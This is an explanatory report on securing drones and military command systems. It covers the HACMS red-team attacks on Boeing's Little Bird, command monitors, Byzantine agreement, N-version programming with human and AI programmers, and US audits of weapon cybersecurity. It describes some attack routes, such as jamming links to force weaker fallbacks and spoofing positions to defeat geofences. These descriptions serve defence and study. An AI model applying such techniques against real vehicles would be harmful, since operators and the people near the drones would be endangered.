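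The Little Bird's final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017 in Arizona. A malicious USB device built by the red team was plugged into the socket where technicians normally put the data recorder's drive. In the old software, the device's virus spread from the recorder to the rest of the mission computer and folded the camera away, which would have ended the mission. The new software confined the virus to the recorder's compartment.

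The other attack imitated a supplier who had tampered with the camera software. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point its camera is aimed at, so the camera software must send coordinates to the flight software. Boeing altered the camera software to send a point outside the geofence. seL4 let the coordinates through because they came over a permitted channel. The geofence component continuously compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary, and it made the helicopter stop and hover before crossing. The geofence was a simple rectangle, so a false point inside it would have passed the check.

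These attacks compromised the recorder and the camera software but not the safety of the flight. The flight is weaker evidence than the red team's work on the ground, because the engineers had chosen the attacks in advance and practised the demonstration, and the virus targeted only the camera. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team found the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and recorded no failure of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

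Accounts differ on who was aboard. Rockwell Collins mentions an "onboard safety pilot", and Klein and colleagues write that the safety pilot did not touch the controls. DARPA says that "two test pilots" were aboard and that they noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. One of two pilots aboard may have served as the safety pilot, or DARPA may have combined this flight with one of the practice flights, but none of the accounts confirms either explanation. Project engineers wrote the accounts that mention a single safety pilot soon after the event, so those are probably more reliable on who was in charge of the controls.

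According to all three accounts, at least one person was aboard during the attacks. DARPA presents this as a sign that it trusted the software enough to risk the pilots' lives. The risk was smaller than that suggests, because the safety pilot could switch off the automated system and fly by hand.

### Harmful orders through permitted channels

The HACMS engineers assumed that an authorised user may order a military drone to do anything, including crash. Cofer and colleagues concede that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". Even if the barriers inside the drone worked perfectly, it would still carry out the attacker's orders.

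Amorim and colleagues call these "stealthy attacks" and tried to stop them with a monitor named DATUM, which checks each order against rules before the autopilot receives it. An attacker who controls the drone's operating system can route orders around a monitor, so the team used seL4 to put the network software in one compartment and the monitor and autopilot in another. Orders from the network can then reach the autopilot only through the monitor.

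They wrote rules for three known weaknesses:

- **Settings that are safe only in combination.** PX4 accepts a maximum pitch rate, the speed at which the drone tips forwards or backwards, of up to 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier research found that about an eighth of that could cause a crash if certain other settings were high. The monitor checks the settings together.
- **An order at the wrong moment.** The monitor rejects an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing.
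- **Leftover waypoints.** In one incident, a pilot resent a mission after an error, and the drone later went back to following the old one. The monitor requires exactly the number of waypoints that the ground station has announced.

The monitor detected all three attacks. The researchers also measured the average message delay and memory use in simulated flights:

| Design | Delay, ArduPilot | Delay, PX4 | Memory, ArduPilot | Memory, PX4 |
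|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

Isolation causes most of the added delay, and the monitor adds only about a quarter of a millisecond. PX4's delay rises almost sevenfold, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers just 14 centimetres in 6.9 milliseconds.

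Detecting all three attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind. An attack that nobody has thought of may not break any rule. The evaluation also concentrated on delay and memory rather than on how often the monitor blocks legitimate orders. A rule about climbing depends on a barometer, so an attacker who can falsify its readings may still be able to open the parachute.

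Such rules also take choices away from the operator. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute against the rules to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. For similar reasons, Cofer and colleagues refused to restrict authorised users. A civilian search team has little need to crash its own drones, so it could accept strict rules. An air force might prefer to let a second person override the monitor, although an attacker could then try to deceive both people.

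### Larger systems and cheaper proofs

seL4 has since moved on to software that coordinates several drones. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports on a project called INSPECTA at Collins Aerospace. The company's RapidEdge software takes a goal from an operator and lets the drones divide up the work among themselves. The team ran it unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, and it completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included a real onboard computer.

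INSPECTA had therefore reached roughly the first step of the helicopter's redesign. The virtual machine limits what the mission software can reach outside it, but an attacker who got inside it could still alter the drones' plans. Two of the RapidEdge applications had to run elsewhere in the simulation because they didn't fit on one processor core and seL4's support for multiple cores was unfinished. The team planned to add a firewall and a behaviour monitor later.

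The labor that proofs require has been the main reason to protect a small kernel instead of proving the whole system correct. The original proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That is 500 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, proving the Little Bird's original mission software correct would have taken 174 person-years.

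AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody could review that much by hand, but a program can check it. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks.

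The checker can't judge whether a proof covers the right property. Some of Anthropic's proofs show that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. A similar proof for a drone could rule out the missing length check that lets a doctored mission file take over the computer, but it would not show that the route in the file is safe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. If an engineer enters the wrong corners for a geofence, a correct proof will show only that the helicopter stays inside the area those corners define.

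AI could still change how engineers use isolation by reducing the work needed to prove code correct. The Little Bird's engineers left its camera and recorder software largely as it was, partly because they lacked the resources to rewrite it. With AI, they could prove more of that code free of memory errors, which would give an attacker fewer ways into a compartment. Drivers would remain difficult to verify until manufacturers supplied accurate models of their devices.

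### Encryption that owners can replace

The HACMS design also assumed that attackers couldn't break its cryptography. If someone could forge the station's authentication, the drone would accept false orders as genuine, and isolation would not help.

This assumption became less secure in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

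*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of public-key cryptography. MAVLink's message signing uses neither, but manufacturers often sign firmware with one or the other. An attacker who could forge such a signature could install altered software that the vehicle would accept as an official update.

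Tsai also quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone who records a drone's messages in 2026 and decrypts them in 2032 may learn where it flew and what it filmed, but can't change that flight. If the drone is still in service in 2032 with the same signature method, the attacker can also send it forged orders or firmware.

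Vehicles can easily stay in service that long. The Unmanned Little Bird first flew in 2004, with a safety pilot aboard, and Boeing was still testing new software on it in 2017. A drone's owner may have to bring in every aircraft to update it, while an internet company can update most of its servers remotely. Some radios and security chips can't run a new algorithm at all. Post-quantum signatures also tend to be much longer than the ones they replace, which is a problem on a slow radio link.

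Replacing the cryptography once may not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature method. No production system was at risk, but a vehicle with HAWK built permanently into its hardware would have had a serious problem. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to be able to change algorithms as well as adopt the new standards.

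Isolation makes it easier to replace a broken cryptographic algorithm. The HACMS quadcopter kept encryption and decryption in separate components, so engineers could replace them without rewriting the camera or flight software. The replacement has to arrive by a route that doesn't depend on the broken algorithm, such as a technician with a trusted computer or an update with a second signature from a different kind of algorithm. The owner then has to disable the old algorithm on every vehicle and ground station, because an attacker can still exploit it on any that accept it.

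## Do methods built for accidental faults work against an attacker?

Isolation can confine an intruder to one component, but the mission may still depend on that component's work. Engineers usually handle a similar problem, hardware that wears out, with redundancy. Several units do the same job, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each of three units fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more fail at once only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

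Voting works only if all the healthy units start from the same data. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a faulty sensor can send different values to different computers. Connecting all the computers to one wire doesn't solve this, because one computer may read a weak signal as 0 and another as 1. The computers have to compare what they received, and a faulty one may give false answers at that stage too.

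### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues described the problem as one of generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must guarantee two things:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

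Suppose the commander is a ground control station and the lieutenants are two drones, A and B. Each knows who sent a message, but the messages carry no signatures that a third party could check. An adversary controls one of the three. Drone A might face either of these situations:

1. The station is honest and orders both drones to search. The adversary controls B, which tells A that the station ordered it to return.
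2. The adversary controls the station, which orders A to search and B to return. B honestly tells A about its order.

Drone A receives the same messages in both situations, so it can't tell them apart. It has to search when the station is honest, so it has to search in both. By the same reasoning, B has to return whenever the station orders it to, whatever A reports. An adversary who controls the station can therefore order A to search and B to return, and the two honest drones will obey different orders. Further messages don't help, because the adversary can keep the lie consistent.

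Adding a third drone solves the problem. Each drone tells the other two what the station ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If drone C lies, A and B still have two correct copies each. If the station lies, all three drones are honest, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice. When there is no majority, they follow a default order, which Lamport and colleagues set as "retreat".

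In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. If some method let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors, three computers could use it by each playing the part of *f* generals. One compromised computer would account for only *f* traitors, so the other two could still reach agreement, which is impossible when one of three participants is a traitor. The search team's six components can therefore tolerate one traitor, but they would need a seventh to tolerate two. The number of messages also grows quickly, from up to 6 in the last round with four participants and one traitor to up to 120 with seven participants and two traitors.

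### What signatures change

If the station signs its orders, drone B can no longer invent one. A compromised station can still sign two conflicting orders, but the drones will show them to each other and see that the station is faulty, so both can follow the same default. Three participants are enough to handle one traitor. Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages work with any number of traitors.

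The proof depends on conditions that an attacker can try to break:

- **Nobody can forge an honest participant's signature.** A simple code is enough to catch random malfunctions, but Lamport and colleagues note that a "malicious intelligence" turns this into a problem of cryptography. PX4's message signing, with its single shared key, doesn't meet the condition.
- **Honest participants can reach one another**, directly or through other honest participants. A jammer may cut them off.
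- **A participant can tell when a message is missing.** This requires a time limit and clocks that roughly agree. Drones that set their clocks by satellite could lose that agreement if a spoofer reached only some of them.

Even when all the conditions hold, the method guarantees only that the honest participants agree. If a compromised station sends every drone the same harmful order, they will all agree to carry it out. Four honest drones that receive the same false satellite signal will also agree on the wrong position.

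### One flaw in every copy

The guarantee also ends once the adversary controls more than *f* participants. Take four units that can tolerate one traitor, and suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of compromising each, independently of the others. The chance of losing two or more is

$$6(0.01)^2(0.99)^2 + 4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4 \approx 0.06\%$$

If all four units instead share one flaw that the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting, there is a 1 per cent chance that all four will be compromised together. The system is then about 17 times as likely to fail, and the four units together are no safer than one.

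Redundant copies can increase the risk that secrets are stolen. If the units' flaws are independent, the attacker has a 3.9 per cent chance of getting into at least one of the four units, and one may be enough to steal the flight plan.

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) explain in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* that finding a new flaw and writing a program to exploit it takes time, but repeating the attack on an identical copy takes very little. If the copies have no flaws in common, an attacker needs *f* + 1 different flaws to defeat a system that tolerates *f* compromised copies, and the owner may fix one before the attacker finds the next. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on whether software from different developers has different flaws.

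### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. This was expected to improve reliability, assuming the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

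Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

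Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also puts them on a line. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Students at different universities made the same errors, so keeping the teams apart didn't prevent them.

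The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming and a co-author of the definitions of fault, error and failure used earlier. He blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. His group had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed during the development of six programs.

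In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that Avižienis's group had tested for independence. They added that their own programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier experiment by one of the critics. A NASA-led team that included that critic later tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

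Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, but they claimed less than some of their critics suggested. They concluded that engineers can't calculate the benefit of voting by assuming that programs fail independently, not that voting is useless. In their own experiment, groups of three programs failed on only about 0.004 per cent of inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail.

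### The same test with AI programmers

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI has made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

| Experiment | Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
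|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 115 | 429 |

Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written by different agents and in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

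Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting a single bad program that accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting did little about the shared mistake. Almost a third of the possible groups of three still failed on some inputs, and the worst group failed on 419.

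For accidental faults, 419 failures in a million may be tolerable, since an input that triggers the mistake turns up by chance about once in 2,400 tries. An attacker who knows about the mistake can supply such an input every time. A failure rate measured on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to how well the system would withstand an attack.

Using different AI models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than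 the programming language or the wording of the request.

### Different operating systems

Few organisations would write four operating systems, but they can install four existing ones. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, examined 1,887 vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database had listed for 11 operating systems since 1994. They counted how many affected both members of each pair. The counts below leave out flaws in add-on applications and flaws that an attacker can't exploit remotely:

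| Pair | Shared vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 81 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 32 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 11 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 0 |

An owner has to choose systems before knowing what flaws will turn up in them. To imitate this, Garcia and colleagues used data up to 2005 to choose four systems with few shared flaws: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. From 2006 to 2010, only one vulnerability affected more than one of the four, while four copies of Debian, the best single system on the earlier record, would have shared nine.

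This is better evidence for diversity than the programming experiments, probably because the operating systems had separate histories and much of their code differed. But one shared flaw is enough to defeat a group of four that can tolerate only one traitor. Diversity also can't remove a flaw in a standard that every system follows. One vulnerability affected nine of the 11 systems because it was in the design of TCP, a basic internet protocol.

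The database lists reported flaws, not attacks, and Garcia and colleagues caution that some entries may name too many or too few systems. Popular systems also get more attention from researchers. So the exact counts are uncertain, but the large difference between related and unrelated systems is probably real.

Diversity in one layer may not help much if the layers around it are the same. For example, running different operating systems on the search team's drones wouldn't remove the risk from the maintenance laptop they all share.

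### The redundancy paradox

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh use the term "redundancy paradox" for the danger that a drone's backup link gives an attacker a less secure link to target. The attacker may only have to jam the main link, because the drone then switches to the backup automatically.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of taking over a drone while it is using its backup link. If the main link fails only by accident, on 2 per cent of missions, the backup adds a risk of 0.2 per cent per mission. If the attacker can jam the main link at will, the risk is 10 per cent. An engineer who assumed that the main link fails only by accident would underestimate the risk fiftyfold.

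The switch may also happen within a single link. For example, a fake mobile phone base station may cause a device to connect without encryption. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh therefore recommend that a vehicle check the authentication and encryption of a link before switching to it, and record why it switched. Without that record, an operator may see only that the connection dropped briefly and came back.

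A search drone that refuses to switch to any weaker backup link may lose contact altogether. As a compromise, it could accept only certain orders over the backup, such as "return" or "hold position" but not a new route. An attacker who forced the switch could then interrupt the mission but not redirect it.

### A simple controller in reserve

Voting among similar programs requires several good solutions to the same difficult problem. An alternative called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, needs only one complex program and a much simpler one that engineers can check thoroughly. Aviation engineers usually call the general approach runtime assurance. It has three parts:

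- A complex controller flies the mission. It may contain millions of lines of code or a learned model that nobody can fully verify.
- A simple controller can do only something safe, such as stop and hover.
- A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over now. It switches control just before the answer becomes no.

For a drone that must not cross a boundary, the monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. At speed *v*, with a switching delay *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the distance needed is

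$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the complex controller in charge until the drone, heading straight for the boundary, is 60 metres away. The geofence on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird worked in much the same way.

This method also works well against attacks because the monitor works the same way regardless of why the drone is heading for the boundary. A programming error, malware and a false order all produce the same dangerous motion. The calculation also doesn't assume that faults are random or independent.

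A design that relies on a monitor and a simple controller assumes that the attacker can't alter either one, so both need the kind of isolation that seL4 provides. They also need the drone's true position. If a spoofer makes the drone appear 100 metres farther from the boundary than it is, the monitor will act too late and the drone will stop 100 metres past the intended point. An independent position sensor is therefore as important as a correct monitor.

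The monitor also doesn't detect any harm that engineers left out of its definition of safety. An attacker could keep the drone away from the boundary but fly it in circles until the search failed, or turn its camera away from a missing person.

### The Sentinel

Detecting that kind of attack requires a monitor that has some information about the mission. *Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) describes one such monitor, the Sentinel, which the University of Virginia and the Georgia Tech Research Institute built for the US Department of Defense. The Sentinel was part of the System-Aware Cybersecurity programme, which aimed to protect a system's most important functions even against a trusted insider or a compromised supplier.

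The Sentinel is a separate, specially protected computer that watches those functions from within the system. The team made it small enough to fit on a research drone with a commercial autopilot and a movable camera, then developed simulated attacks on both navigation and surveillance:

| Function | Simulated attack |
|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Moved the drone's apparent position away from its true one |
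| Flight plan | Changed the waypoints |
| Camera mount | Sent false commands to the camera |
| Video system | Interfered with the images or their processing |

The Sentinel checked for false camera commands by looking for erratic movements and comparing the commands with the mission's context. A command to retract the camera, for instance, is normal before landing but suspicious in the middle of a search.

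The team tested the Sentinel in flight at Blakely, Georgia, from 7 to 10 October 2014, and Horowitz and colleagues report that it protected the drone. The flights showed that such a monitor can work within the size and power limits of a small aircraft. But the Sentinel's developers wrote the attacks, so the flights are weaker evidence than the Little Bird tests, in which independent hackers tried to defeat the defences. Four days of flying is also too short to establish how often the Sentinel would raise false alarms in years of normal use.

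A monitor with access to the navigation system, camera and ground station is a valuable target. Engineers can limit the danger by letting it block or reverse changes, such as an altered waypoint, but not issue new orders.

### Recovering while the attacker is still there

Verissimo, Correia and colleagues use the term "intrusion tolerance" for designs that assume some intrusions will succeed and keep the system working anyway. One method is to restore each unit regularly from a clean copy, whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion.

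Suppose an attacker needs five days to break into each of four different units, and the system can tolerate the loss of one. Without restoration, the attacker controls a second unit on day 10 and defeats the system. If the owner restores every unit at least every four days, the first is clean again by day 9. But the owner then needs at least five units, because while one of four is restarting, the other three can't tolerate a compromised unit among them.

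A clean copy usually has the same flaw as the copy it replaces, so an attacker who knows the flaw may break in again within minutes. Garcia and colleagues describe a remedy by Roeder and Schneider, who restarted each unit with an automatically altered version of its program. The new version does the same job but arranges its memory differently, so an attack written for the old arrangement will probably crash the program instead of taking control. Roeder and Schneider used this method in a firewall and a storage service. *DIVERSYS* (Garcia, Neves and Bessani, 2012) proposes a restoration system that uses different operating systems for the same reason.

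Even a failed attack of this kind may do damage, since a crash interrupts the service. A ground station with spare computers is easier to restore than a drone, which can't restart its only flight controller in mid-air. The drone can restart less critical parts in flight, as the military research quadcopter did with its camera software, and restart the rest after it lands.

### When the attacker wants the safe mode

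If a system can't keep working normally, it can switch to a degraded mode that does less but avoids the worst harm. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely by other procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed.

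Two programs are enough to detect a disagreement, but not to tell which program is right. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of taking over each railway program. Setting a false green signal, which could cause a collision, requires taking over both, so the chance is 0.01 per cent, down from 1 per cent with one program. But taking over either one is enough to turn the signals red and cause a shutdown, so the chance of that roughly doubles, to about 2 per cent.

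Accepting a delay to avoid a collision makes sense when faults are accidental, because a rare delay does much less harm than a collision. But an attacker may want the delay. The default order to retreat in the generals' problem has the same weakness, because a traitorous commander who wants a retreat can cause one by sending no order.

Many drones return home when they lose contact with the operator. Someone who jams the link can therefore end the mission, and may also know where the drone will go next. They could wait along the route to capture it, or follow it back to the operators. A spoofer could also give it a false position on the way, when the operator can't correct it. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe how an attacker might jam a drone's 5G connection so that it switches to a satellite, then slow the satellite link until the drone's emergency procedures start.

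A drone can make its movements harder for an attacker to predict by continuing its approved mission for a while after losing contact, or by choosing among several landing sites. The owner can change the sites for each flight and sign the list before take-off. But an unpredictable drone is a danger to others, and air traffic controllers need to know where it might go. A civilian team could give them the full list of sites in advance without publishing it. An army may prefer to keep the list within the unit and accept a greater risk of collision.

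## How well are fielded systems protected, and who is responsible?

Isolation, signed messages and independent monitors protect a system only if its owner uses them. The fullest public record of how often owners do so covers American weapons, because the US government publishes audits of them. Testers have found serious weaknesses in these weapons for more than a decade, and their tests often leave out the connections between systems.

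### The 2018 audit

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. The testers routinely found flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. They used fairly simple tools, mostly went unnoticed, and benefited from basic mistakes such as poor password management and unencrypted communications. OODA Loop (2018) describes a case in which two testers got into a system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day.

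Officials in charge of the weapons told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. Boeing's engineers had been just as confident about the Unmanned Little Bird before the red team broke in.

GAO thought that the known flaws were a small part of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover the full range of threats. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's conclusion that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed with too little attention to cybersecurity. However, the weapons were still in development, so engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before soldiers received them. Outsiders cannot check, because GAO withheld the weapons' names for security reasons.

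### What has changed since

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Pentagon guidance recommended testing cybersecurity during development, when flaws are easier to fix, but fewer major programmes completed the key assessments on time than a year earlier. Of 19 rapid programmes, which are supposed to finish within five years, four had completed the assessments on time or planned to. The separate programmes for the B-52 bomber's new engines and radar each plan to run two important cybersecurity tests only after production starts.

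Most programmes also had no strategy for zero trust, under which a system checks every request, wherever it comes from. Some said this was because their weapon had no network connection. That is a poor reason if technicians plug laptops into the weapon, because an infected laptop can pass on malware. A worm may have entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant this way.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses whether 12 systems could survive attack. Six could, four could not and two could only partly, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems had passed. The rise from 30 to 50 per cent is weak evidence of progress, because six passes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent, and the office did not choose the systems at random.

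More important for mixed systems, the same report shows that DOT&E approved many test plans only with conditions, often because a plan did not cover all the systems to which the weapon connects. In some tests, the people playing the attackers were barred from certain networks. For the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of linked systems that US Cyber Command uses in its operations, DOT&E had too little data to judge how the whole would perform under cyberattack.

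DOT&E now has fewer people to look for such gaps because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 90 programmes left the office's oversight list after the order. Some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. It is unclear how many programmes remain on the list, because Breaking Defense gives a total of 173 for May, before the removals, and DOT&E gives the same total for the end of September.

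### A "very high risk" prototype

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a mixed system for a whole army. It links soldiers, commanders, vehicles and sensors so that people can see the same map and pass a target to a gun crew in seconds. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers: the applications people use, the shared data that feed them, the computers and cloud storage underneath, and the radios and satellite links that carry the data.

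In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies. Anduril said that it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, gives his main findings:

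| Weakness | What Chiulli found | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job | One stolen login would open everything |
| Logging | The platform kept no record of what users did | Staff could not work out what the intruder had read or changed |
| Third-party applications | Some had skipped the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious code flaws, and three others each had over 200 flaws awaiting review | Several possible ways in |

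These weaknesses make each other worse. An intruder who got in through a flawed application could read widely without leaving a trail, and Chiulli warned that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes him criticizing an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied that the review had helped the Army sort through and reduce the vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

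None of these replies disputes what Chiulli found in early September. Palantir's reply covers only its own product, while the memo concerned the combined platform. Software with no known bugs can still show secret data to the wrong person if nobody has set the permissions. The repairs may also have taken longer than the headline on Collins's article suggests. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary by a news aggregator, reports that Garciga said the Army had fixed most problems within days or weeks but one application still needed work.

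### From prototype to delivery

By summer 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, told reporters that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

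The Army is also adding attribute-based access control, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Under this method, access depends on facts about the user and the data, such as a soldier's clearance and unit. This directly addresses Chiulli's first complaint, if the Army sets the rules well.

Limits on access matter more because logging in has become easier. An early version of the tablet software required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once. Soldiers are less likely to try to bypass a login they can use easily, but an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet may get more from it.

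In June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer for all units, with Anduril in charge and Palantir and Raft as partners. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) adds that troops in Colorado had used NGC2 the month before under simulated cyber and electronic attack. In July, about 10,000 people took part in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. Equipment overheated and connections dropped, and some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. Whiteboards are slow, but they can be used during a network failure, like the hand-operated breakers at Ukraine's substations.

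The Army declared the prototype phase over at the end of the exercise. In September it began giving III Armored Corps the computers and communications equipment, but not yet the data and application layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which commands troops in the Pacific region, is due to get all four layers. In October the Army agreed to pay nine companies a total of $93.6 million to write applications, two weeks after giving Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to develop the data layer further (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

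### What outsiders can check

The evidence that the Army has fixed the flaws described in the memo consists largely of statements by the Army and by companies that sell parts of the platform. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is good independent evidence about heat and lost connections, because its reporter spent four days at the desert exercise and spoke to dozens of soldiers. But nobody can tell from a visit whether an intruder in one application could reach another.

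GAO has read the Army's own test reports on NGC2. One report, on an exercise in early 2026, found the communications layer resilient, although the exercise had not pushed it to its limits. The report left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests. DOT&E's annual report for the year to September 2025 has no separate entry for NGC2, which was a few months old at the time.

The suspicious application is also hard to interpret. It is encouraging that the tools caught it, but we can't tell from the account whether anyone had tampered with the application or how many others the tools missed.

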